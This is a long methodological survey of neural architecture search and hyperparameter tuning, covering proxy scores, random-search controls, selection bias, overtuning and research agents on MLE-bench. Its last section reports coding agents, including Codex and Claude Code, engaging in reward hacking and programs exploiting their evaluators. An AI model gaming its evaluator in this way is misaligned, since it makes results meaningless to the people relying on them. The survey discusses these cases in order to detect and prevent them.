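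DARTS remains a common baseline in research. *LP-NAS* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) argues that most repairs to DARTS keep its crude single training step. Its own method looks for changes to the architecture that keep the weights at an optimum, and it reports better results than standard DARTS on both CIFAR datasets. The original DARTS is a poor choice outside the settings it was tuned for, and a repaired version still needs its final network checked by full training.

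Supernets are also hard to combine with program search. Every candidate must be part of one network that exists before the search starts, but a language model writing free-form code can produce layers that no supernet contains. This is one reason systems such as autoresearch use short training runs.

### Learned predictors

A performance predictor is a model that estimates a candidate's score from a description of its architecture. A search might train 200 candidates in full, fit the predictor to their accuracies, use it to rank 100,000 others, and then train only the top ten. Each prediction takes little computation, but as Peng and colleagues note, preparing the training examples can take a lot. Predictors suit large spaces that several searches will use, because the initial computation is then spread across those searches.

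Predictors can also be combined with the other shortcuts. *RANK-NOSH* combines one with successive halving, so that weak candidates can serve as training examples for the predictor without being fully trained themselves. *Fitting the Search Space* fits a predictor to supernet scores, which averages out some of their random error. The predictor cannot correct consistent errors in those scores, such as inflated scores for operations that learn quickly.

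The main risk is that the search moves to a region where the predictor had few training examples. Retraining the predictor on new candidates as the search proceeds reduces this risk. The method was still current in 2026, when CVF's *Sixth Workshop on Neural Architecture Search* included a benchmark for object detectors with "self-evolving predictors".

### Scores computed without training

Training-free scores, also called zero-cost proxies, come from a network whose weights are still random. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, pass a batch of images through the untrained network and record which units are active for each image. Their score is based on how much these patterns differ between images. If two images produce nearly the same pattern, the network will probably be poor at distinguishing them. Such scores take seconds to compute,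 and the one in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) takes about two seconds per network.

A simpler alternative is to count the parameters, since larger networks are often more accurate. According to Peng and colleagues, NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero, a 2022 comparison of 13 training-free scores, found that most did not work well across different search spaces and tasks, and that counting parameters or operations sometimes worked better. In Peng and colleagues' own test on 500 small Transformers (the type of network behind language models), the parameter count had a Spearman correlation of 0.653 with performance on language tasks. Of eight more elaborate scores from earlier work, one reached 0.666 and the other seven were between −0.071 and 0.177.

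Their new measure, SWAP-Score, counts activity patterns by unit instead of by image. Suppose a network has five units and sees three images. If the units' patterns, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, are 101, 101, 011, 110 and 000, four of them are distinct and the score is 4. A second version multiplies the score by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count, which favours networks near a chosen size. Peng and colleagues also applied this size correction to the parameter count itself. These are the Spearman correlations, with CIFAR-10 accuracy for the first three rows:

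| Space | Parameters | Parameters, size-corrected | SWAP-Score | SWAP-Score, size-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 500 Transformers | 0.653 | – | 0.711 | – |

SWAP-Score beats the plain parameter count in every row, but only slightly for Transformers. On NAS-Bench-101, its whole advantage comes from the size correction, which contradicts the paper's claim of a clear margin on all benchmarks. The activity patterns do add information beyond size on NAS-Bench-201.

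The abstract's correlation of 0.93 comes from 1,000 networks in the DARTS space, scored with batches of eight images. With batches of 128, the correlation fell to 0.649. Peng and colleagues explain that larger batches saturate the score in small networks, because once almost every unit has its own pattern, the score is little more than a count of units. They could find the best batch size because they already knew the networks' accuracies, which someone starting a new search would not know.

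A search guided by SWAP-Score took six minutes and found networks with average CIFAR-10 errors between 2.48% and 2.65%, depending on the target size. But the best random network that Yang and colleagues trained from the same search space did about as well, so these low errors are weak evidence for the score.

Training-free scores can also change when the random weights or the images change. *Variation Matters* (2025) evaluates each network ten times and uses a statistical test instead of an average to compare the results. The gains were mostly small compared with the spread between runs. Researchers also cannot use these scores to choose a learning rate or training schedule, because neither affects an untrained network.

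### Checking a proxy score

The basic check is to train a random sample of candidates in full and compare their ranking with the proxy's. *OPANAS* (2021), a search for object detectors, used 15 candidates. With a sample that small, a proxy unrelated to accuracy would get a Kendall's tau above 0.3 about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a sample of 50. *Towards Efficient Few-shot Graph Neural Architecture Search via Partitioning Gradient Contribution* (2025) compared 50, drawn from 180 trained networks. To save compute, it trained them on 30% of the data and with fewer layers than usual, so its reference ranking was also a proxy.

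Training some of the sampled candidates twice, with different seeds, helps in judging a proxy's score. If the rankings from the two full training runs agree with a tau of only 0.5, a proxy that reaches 0.45 is already good, and a more elaborate one would gain little. The same candidates should also be ranked by parameter count, because a proxy that can't beat that ranking isn't worth running.

The top of the ranking should be checked separately. One way is to count how many of the truly best candidates fall in the proxy's top tenth. If the best candidate is usually in that tenth but rarely first, the proxy is good enough to make a shortlist, and full training can pick the winner from it. The length of the shortlist should depend on how far down the proxy's ranking the best candidates tend to appear.

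Checking the proxy once at the start may not be enough, since a search soon moves to candidates that differ from a random sample. Periodically training a few of the current top-scoring candidates in full will show whether the proxy still ranks them correctly. If proxy scores keep rising from one check to the next while real accuracy stays flat, it's time to stop the search or change the proxy.

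## Testing the search against simpler alternatives

A search can return an excellent network without contributing much to its quality. Almost every network in the search space may be good, or the researchers may have trained the winner more carefully than its rivals. To show that the search helped, they need to compare it with a simpler method under the same conditions.

### Four controls

1. Random search in the same space. If a method beats a hand-designed network but not random search, the credit belongs to whoever designed the space. The random search must also be allowed to keep its best candidate, judged on the validation data.

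2. An equal budget. Trying more candidates raises the best score under any search rule, so both sides need the same compute. This includes any compute spent on tuning the search method.

3. The same training recipe. The recipe is everything about the final training run except the architecture, such as its length, the learning rate schedule and data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

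4. Several seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in a run. Researchers need to repeat the whole search with new seeds, as well as the final training, because two searches with the same method can end at different designs.

A random control can be too weak to show whether a search method helps. In *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks*, Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to balance a simulated pendulum, and a controller could replace the network's architecture after every 200 practice episodes. The controller increasingly favoured architectures that had scored well, and it beat a "random" controller. But the random controller drew a new architecture every time and never returned to the best one, so it finished each run with an arbitrary choice from the 27 available. It also deleted three quarters of the stored experience at nearly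 every switch. A real random search would have kept its best architecture, so the experiment only shows that remembering scores is useful.

### How these controls became established

Early architecture search papers compared their methods with few random architectures. The ENAS paper used one, and the DARTS paper used eight on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, and 24 on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same budget as DARTS. By stopping weak candidates early, it tried more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank in two GPU days. The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, and lower is better.

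| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| ENAS, its network retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| DARTS, new run | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights, first seeds | 55.5 |
| Random search with shared weights, second seeds | 56.5 |
| Hand-designed network with an improved output layer | 54.4 |

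With a fair budget, random search trailed the published DARTS result by 0.7 points instead of 3.7. On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. The hand-designed network beat every searched one on Penn Treebank, although Li and Talwalkar expect their network to improve too with the better output layer.

The two runs of random search with shared weights differ by a full point, which is more than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping. Li and Talwalkar also tuned this method by choosing among four versions. The version with DARTS's own settings produced networks that averaged a validation perplexity of 65.9 after a shortened training run. The networks from their new run of DARTS averaged 66.0, so DARTS's way of choosing operations showed no visible benefit in this comparison.

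Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. None supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly: the search code, the code for the final evaluation, a record of any extra tuning, and the random seeds.

Yang and colleagues extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random networks from the method's own space and the networks from eight separate searches, all with that method's recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement:

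$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

Both accuracies are averages, so a search method can beat this baseline more easily than it could beat random search, which would keep the best of its eight networks. Even so, the searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. Only P-DARTS improved on random networks on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%. The results were more consistent on CIFAR-10, probably because researchers had tuned most of the methods on it. None of the eight papers reported how long that tuning took.

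Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of the training recipe by training eight random networks from the DARTS space in ten ways. The simplest recipe used none of the usual tricks. The most elaborate added heavy augmentation and several forms of regularisation, widened the networks, and increased training from 600 to 1,500 epochs. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between these two recipes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. A paper that combined a new search method with a newer recipe could therefore report a record even if the search did not improve accuracy.

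Tabular benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-201 soon made these controls easy to apply. Elsewhere they still take a lot of compute, but some recent work includes them. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compared evolution with random search in the space its language model had built, and each did better on three of the six tasks. In another control, the model kept its first architecture and used 160 evaluations to improve only the training settings. Searching over architectures and settings together gave a better result on five of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, for example, tuning the settings alone reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while the joint search reached 11.2%.

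A second test retrained AgentNAS's final networks with the recipe of einspace, the rival system. This splits the gap between the two systems into a part that remains under the same recipe and a part that comes from AgentNAS's own recipe:

| Task | einspace error | AgentNAS, einspace's recipe | AgentNAS, own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.4% | 58.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFARTile | 37.2% | 18.0% | 8.5% |
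| Language | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Chesseract | 38.1% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

AgentNAS still wins on these four tasks under einspace's recipe, but it loses on the other two. The paper's conclusion that the architecture accounts for much of the gain holds for CIFARTile and Chesseract, but on Spherical about three quarters of the gap comes from the recipe. The split is approximate, because AgentNAS chose its networks under its own recipe and they may suit einspace's poorly.

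### Nine methods on autoresearch

The same controls can test whether a language model agent is better than ordinary hyperparameter optimisation. Ferreira and colleagues ran nine methods on the autoresearch task, each for 24 hours of training time with three seeds. All started from Karpathy's default settings and had the same GPU type and memory limit.

Eight of the nine methods searched a fixed list of 14 settings. A script made this list by collecting every constant named in capital letters from the training code, but the researchers set the ranges by hand. Four of the eight were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees. Three relied on a language model: an agent that proposed settings from the record of past trials, and two versions of LLAMBO. The eighth was Centaur, the hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. The ninth method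 was an agent that could rewrite the training code freely.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues then reran the code-editing agent and Centaur with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows average validation bits per byte.

| Method | Bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials per run | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
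| Starting program | about 0.991 | – | – | – |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |
| LLAMBO, version that hides failures | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 629 | 61% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, version that shows failures | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 496 | 48% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
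| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 334 | 15% |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 340 | 17% |

In this space, random search gained about 0.004 over the starting program, while TPE gained 0.014 over the same program. The choice of search method therefore matters much more here than in the DARTS space, where nearly every network is good.

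The paper says that Opus editing code "still falls short of" TPE, but the two are tied, because the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of either method's variation between seeds. The same applies to the claim that Centaur beats every classical method even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, since that version scored 0.9766. Centaur with Opus has a clearer lead over TPE of 0.0029, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, which is promising but not conclusive with three seeds.

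With only one run per method, CMA-ES could have looked like one of the best methods or worse than the Qwen agent, depending on the seed. Its best seed reached 0.9741, about the same as the average for Centaur with Opus, and its worst reached only 0.9829.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying diverse candidates. Their figures only partly support this. The agent choosing settings had the fewest failures and the worst score, while SMAC did well with a failure rate of 36%. Failed trials also end within 30 seconds, so they use little of the budget. Multiplying the number of trials by the success rate gives between about 245 and 290 full training runs for every method in the table. The methods differed mostly in the quality of the settings they tried in those runs.

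The 24 hours exclude the time the language model needs to respond, which favours the language models. If each response took a minute, 300 trials would take an extra five hours, while TPE's proposals take almost no time. However, the code-editing agent was more limited than Karpathy's. It received the code and the record of past trials and had to reply with a complete new file, without tools for running code or looking up papers. A free-running agent might do better. The experiment also covers only one task, which further limits how far it applies to agents in general.

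### Program search at equal token cost

In program search, the simplest alternative is independent sampling, which means prompting a language model many times for a complete program, with only the task description, and keeping the best one. Papers on evolutionary program search often include this baseline, but they usually compare the two methods at the same number of generated programs. Evolutionary search then uses many more tokens, because its prompts also contain the parent program and other examples.

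Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used the logs of 600 runs to compare how many tokens evolutionary search and independent sampling use per program. They ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, using 40 seeds for each pair of system and task. An evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the pair, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

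The evolutionary systems could divide the token budget among several seeds, and Oved and colleagues used the division that gave the best expected result. For sampling, they calculated the expected best score from a pool of 8,000 attempts. They also removed programs that had exploited the evaluator. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score at equal token cost:

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
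|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Planning data broadcasts between clouds | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution beats sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs, and sampling is slightly ahead on one. Evolution wins by 23% to 28% on the other three, which are all on the Heilbronn problem. The task in that problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

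The geometry makes this plausible. Ten points form 120 triangles, and only the smallest affects the score. Moving a point to enlarge that triangle can shrink several others, so a good arrangement needs many small corrections. An evolved program keeps the corrections made in earlier versions, whereas a fresh sample has to produce a good method in one attempt. On the other four tasks, the model can apparently write a nearly competitive program on the first try.

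A 4% margin can still matter. In the circle-packing comparison by Ishibashi and colleagues, OpenEvolve's result was also about 4% below AlphaEvolve's published result. A gap of that size may justify the whole search for someone who needs a record rather than just a good solution.

The results also depend on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution won by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as it had with GPT-5 mini. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on the three scheduling and planning tasks, evolution's average advantage was 30%. On cloud broadcasts it was between 53% and 59%, compared with almost none with GPT-5 mini. The finding that only one problem benefits from search therefore holds for GPT-5 mini but not in general. Oved and colleagues also note that evolution was still improving when the token budget ran out, while sampling had nearly levelled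 off on most tasks, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution.

Their paper attributes much of evolution's apparent advantage to counting programs. But after they removed the exploits, the average ratio was already only 1.09 at an equal number of programs. Counting tokens instead reduced it to 1.07, and most of the small margins were small under either count.

Tokens are also only part of the budget. Sampling's extra programs all have to be scored, and the token count leaves this out. Suppose a sample costs one unit, an evolved program costs six, and scoring either one costs $s$. For the same total cost, sampling gets this many attempts for each evolved program:

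$$\frac{6 + s}{1 + s}$$

If scoring uses none of the budget, sampling gets six attempts. With $s = 10$ it gets about 1.5, and with $s = 100$ it gets 1.05. Circle packing is close to the first case. In autoresearch, where every score requires a training run, sampling would gain much less. A full comparison would count both training time and the language model's time. Ferreira and colleagues counted only training time, and Oved and colleagues counted only the language model's time.

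### Tabular data

AutoML began with tabular data, such as customer records or laboratory measurements, in systems like Auto-WEKA. Two alternatives now compete with that kind of search. AutoGluon, an open-source system, trains a largely fixed list of models and combines their predictions. TabPFN, a network pretrained to handle new tables, reads the training rows as part of its input and predicts the missing values without further training.

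Combining models helps because they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Real models share many errors, so the gain is smaller. A common method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the model that most improves the combined validation score. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model more weight. A search that returns only its best model discards others it has already trained.

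*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 51 datasets. *Position* (2026) breaks them down into 30 tasks with two classes, 8 with more classes and 13 that predict a number. Erickson and colleagues chose the datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates, rejecting duplicates, artificial tasks and data with known flaws. The older AutoML Benchmark, which compares whole AutoML systems under a time limit of up to four hours, has 104 datasets, of which only 15 passed these checks.

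The study covered 16 types of model. For most of them, Erickson and colleagues tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then either kept the best version or combined several. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, came first when they compared only the best single versions. When they combined versions, two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and another tree-based method (LightGBM) overtook it. The best single versions of these three would have ranked below the combined CatBoost.

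TabPFNv2 can handle at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and ten classes, and 33 of the 51 datasets fall within those limits. On those datasets it beat the other individual models by a large margin, and when tuned and ensembled it also beat AutoGluon. Across the whole benchmark, a simulated ensemble of all the models beat both AutoGluon and every individual model type.

AutoGluon and the models that beat it had different compute budgets. AutoGluon had four hours on CPUs for each dataset split, while a tuned model could use up to an hour for each of its 200 settings, and TabPFN ran on a GPU. All the tuning used random search, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a better search method would help. The paper discloses that the team included developers of both AutoGluon and TabPFN. Its results are from the 2025 launch of a leaderboard that is meant to be updated, so newer models may have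 changed the rankings.

For a new tabular dataset, a few hours of AutoGluon is still a sensible baseline, along with TabPFN if the dataset is small enough. A custom search is worth running only if it can beat these baselines on data that none of the methods used for tuning.

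## Correcting for the luck in the best score

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high even when nobody has cheated, and this selection bias can be estimated.

### How large the bias is

Suppose a search tries 100 networks that all have a true accuracy of 95%, and scores each on 10,000 validation images. The standard error of one score is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

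The standard error is 0.22 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore scores about 95.55%, although it is no better than the other 99. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Candidates | Standard errors above the truth | Bias with 10,000 images | Bias with 1,000 images |
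|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 points | 1.06 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.55 points | 1.73 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 points | 2.23 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.84 points | 2.65 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates $N$, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. Trying 10,000 candidates instead of 100 increases it by only about half, while cutting the validation set to a tenth of its size triples it.

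Candidates scored on the same images rarely have independent errors. If the sample contains many hard images, every score drops and the order of the candidates hardly changes. When the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, if each network misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 images and any two networks share 400 of those mistakes, $\rho$ is about 0.79, and the bias for 100 candidates falls from 0.55 points to 0.25.

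Real differences between candidates also reduce the role of luck. If true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, luck makes up a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate. That share is about 5% when $\tau$ is 1 point and half when $\tau$ is 0.22 points. Luck therefore matters most in search spaces where nearly every candidate is good, and late in a search, when the remaining candidates are close together.

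The random seed used in training is a second source of luck. Someone who uses the winning network with its trained weights keeps the benefit of a lucky training run, but anyone who retrains the design with a new seed loses it.

### When more searching makes the result worse

Inflated scores are mainly harmful when they stop the search from picking the best candidate. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a long search can end with a worse candidate than it had earlier. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points from a known distribution, which let them calculate the true error. They tuned a classifier on each dataset by four-fold cross-validation, which trains on three quarters of the data, scores on the remaining quarter, and averages the scores after each quarter has been held out once. The cross-validation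 error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the 64 points.

They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one setting that controls how sensitive it is to differences between examples, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each column of the data. With ideal tuning, the flexible version could never do worse, because it can copy the simple one by making all its settings equal. But the simple version was significantly better on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On *heart*, which has 170 training examples, the flexible version had a better validation loss (37.0 against 42.6) but a much worse test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

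Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give this effect a name and a definition. Let $\lambda_t^{*}$ be the candidate with the best validation score after $t$ trials. Overtuning is the gap between its test error and the lowest test error of any candidate that has held the lead so far:

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^{*}) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^{*})$$

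Suppose the default settings have a test error of 10%, a later leader reaches 8%, and the final leader has 8.5%. Overtuning is the 0.5-point rise from 8% to 8.5%. Dividing it by the 2 points the search had gained at its best gives a relative overtuning of 0.25, so the search has lost a quarter of its progress. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the default.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this for the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. About 10% ended worse than they started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable for those runs. The studies differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

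Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from one of the seven studies, which varied the conditions systematically. Each run was a random search with 500 trials. The odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and 38% lower with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation split. They were five times higher for CatBoost than for a simple linear model. The odds rose with the number of trials but levelled off towards the end of the budget. In a separate comparison, Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but its losses were about a quarter smaller.

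### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. An agent wins a medal if its result would have placed high enough on the original leaderboard. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. The agents chose among their programs by cross-validation, and the researchers then scored the programs on test data the agents had not seen.

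For AIDE, the leading agent at the time, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. When Toledo and colleagues left the search unchanged but chose the final program by its test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Their improvements to the agents had raised the best medal rate by about eight points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

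Better selection could recover only part of those 9 to 11.6 points, because the highest test score among many programs is partly luck. The same caution applies to their finding that submitting the three programs with the best validation scores adds about ten points, because getting that gain means scoring all three on the test data and counting only the best.

In *AIRA2*, a follow-up from Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the decline. They first let each agent choose its own validation split and report its own score, as in the earlier work. On 30 competitions, the average result beat 56.8% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve the result. They then fixed one split for all candidates, hid its labels from the agents, computed the scores outside the agents' control, and kept a separate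 set of examples for the final choice. The averages rose to 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the decline, rather than the agents overfitting the data. Their main evidence is that choosing the final program on the search's own validation examples worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate set. The correlation calculation above suggests why a fixed split would help. When every candidate picks its own split, the errors are nearly independent and the search favours the candidate with the luckiest split, whereas a common split affects all candidates alike. But the size of each effect is unknown, because the new procedure changed several things at once. For example, it also blocked faulty scoring code, which in one case had produced a perfect validation score on any split.

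### Why popular test sets have held up

The standard test sets of machine learning are still useful, although by this reasoning years of model comparisons by thousands of researchers should have made them useless long ago. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) recounts how Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Models were clearly less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old set mostly did better on the new one too. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

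One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions (the high-$\rho$ case above). Bertran and colleagues propose another, that successful designs take few words to describe, and a short description can hold little information specific to one test set. They tested this by having Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. Scores on the validation data and on hidden data stayed close together. A new agent then received the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, but not the original code or the validation data. It matched the original result, to within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of 41 points in the searches.

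This is good evidence that an agent can reuse a validation set hundreds of times without much harm. But all eight validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents saw only scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, many of the resulting models overfit. MLE-bench is also a harsher test in one respect, because an agent near a threshold can win or lose a medal on a tiny change in score.

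Luck can inflate the best score of an automated search with unlimited submissions much more than a human competitor's, because competitions usually limit submissions and people tend to try ideas they have some reason to believe in. The bias of a single best score grows slowly with the number of trials, but a search can also combine small amounts of luck from many trials.

For an extreme example, suppose we have a validation set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and 1,000 files of random answers. The best file will score about 51.6%. If we reverse all the answers in every file that scored below 50% and let the 1,000 files vote on each question, the vote will score about 60% on these questions but 50% on new ones. A search loop can accumulate luck in a similar way if it keeps every small edit that raises the score and builds the next edit on top of it.

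### Getting a fair estimate

According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), researchers have not agreed on a remedy for overtuning. The available methods suit different amounts of data and compute, and a careful search will combine several.

Nested validation treats the whole search as the thing to be tested. With five outer parts, it works as follows:

1. Set one fifth of the data aside.
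2. Run the complete search on the other four fifths, including its own internal validation.
3. Score the winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the five scores.

In five-fold nested cross-validation, the average score across the outer folds estimates how well the search procedure works, including any harm from overtuning. This requires five searches, plus a sixth on all the data to produce the final model. It is practical for small models on tabular data, where Cawley and Talbot recommend it, but seldom for large networks. Their paper also shows the danger of relying on one split. The classifier that was better on average did worse on 36 of 100 random splits of one dataset.

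Reshuffling means drawing a new validation split for every candidate, so that the search cannot adapt to the quirks of one split. This seems to contradict the AIRA2 result, and the evidence is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that, across all conditions, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. But when the search used one validation split per candidate and ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by 23%. It also led to better final choices in that setting, although it made the winner's validation score more inflated. Reshuffling is therefore worth trying on small datasets with one split per candidate, but repeated cross-validation is safer where compute allows.

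One partial correction is to rescore a shortlist before choosing a winner. Retraining the ten best designs with five new seeds each, and ignoring their original scores, removes the luck of the first training runs but not the luck of the validation examples, which still give the same designs an advantage. Correcting for the latter requires new examples, and setting them aside leaves fewer for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julien-Charles Lévesque in which a separate selection set made the final models worse for this reason. A separate set makes most sense when data are plentiful.

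Limiting the feedback restricts how much a search can learn about the validation set. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well on hidden data as those that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. For accuracy, this scheme also comes with a guarantee. With a chosen level of confidence, the validation score $\hat{R}$ of the model that made the $j$-th improvement differs from its true score $R$ by at most:

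$$|\hat{R} - R| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation examples, $T$ is the number of submissions allowed, $N_j$ is the number of sequences of answers that could have led to the $j$-th improvement, and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of error for that improvement. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The actual gaps in the experiment were between 0 and 1.9 points.

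Program search may need more feedback than a yes or no, since a language model can use an error message or a list of failed cases to repair its code. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tested three program-search systems on ten problems in computer systems. They advise giving the model enough detail to guide its next edit, but not so much that the program overfits the test cases.

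The last step is to test the winner once on held-out data. With 10,000 examples and an accuracy near 95%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.43 percentage points either side of the result. Testing the winner and a baseline on the same examples gives a more precise comparison, because only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up 2% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 points.

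Test data becomes validation data once researchers look at the result and then return to the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their best score out of roughly 150 is too high. They used a held-out benchmark to choose among their leading methods, so they needed a further test.

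## Detecting and preventing metric gaming

The corrections for luck don't help with a candidate that exploits its evaluator. It usually scores just as high with new seeds and new examples, because the flaw it exploits is in the scoring code, not the data.

Exploiting the evaluator in this way is called metric gaming, or reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to NIST, the US standards institute, researchers have long known that AI systems can exploit loopholes in their tasks.

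Metric gaming is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The usual wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the number of database transactions finished per second is a good way to compare schedules that contain every transaction, but a search that maximises this number may find a schedule that omits most of them, which makes the number meaningless for that schedule.

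Luck and a badly chosen goal can also give a useless candidate a high score, but they need different remedies:

| Cause of the high score | Does it survive a rerun? | Does the candidate do what the designer asked? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | No | Yes | New data and new seeds |
| Metric gaming | Yes | No | Check the missing requirement |
| Badly chosen goal | Yes | Yes, but the result isn't useful | Change the metric |

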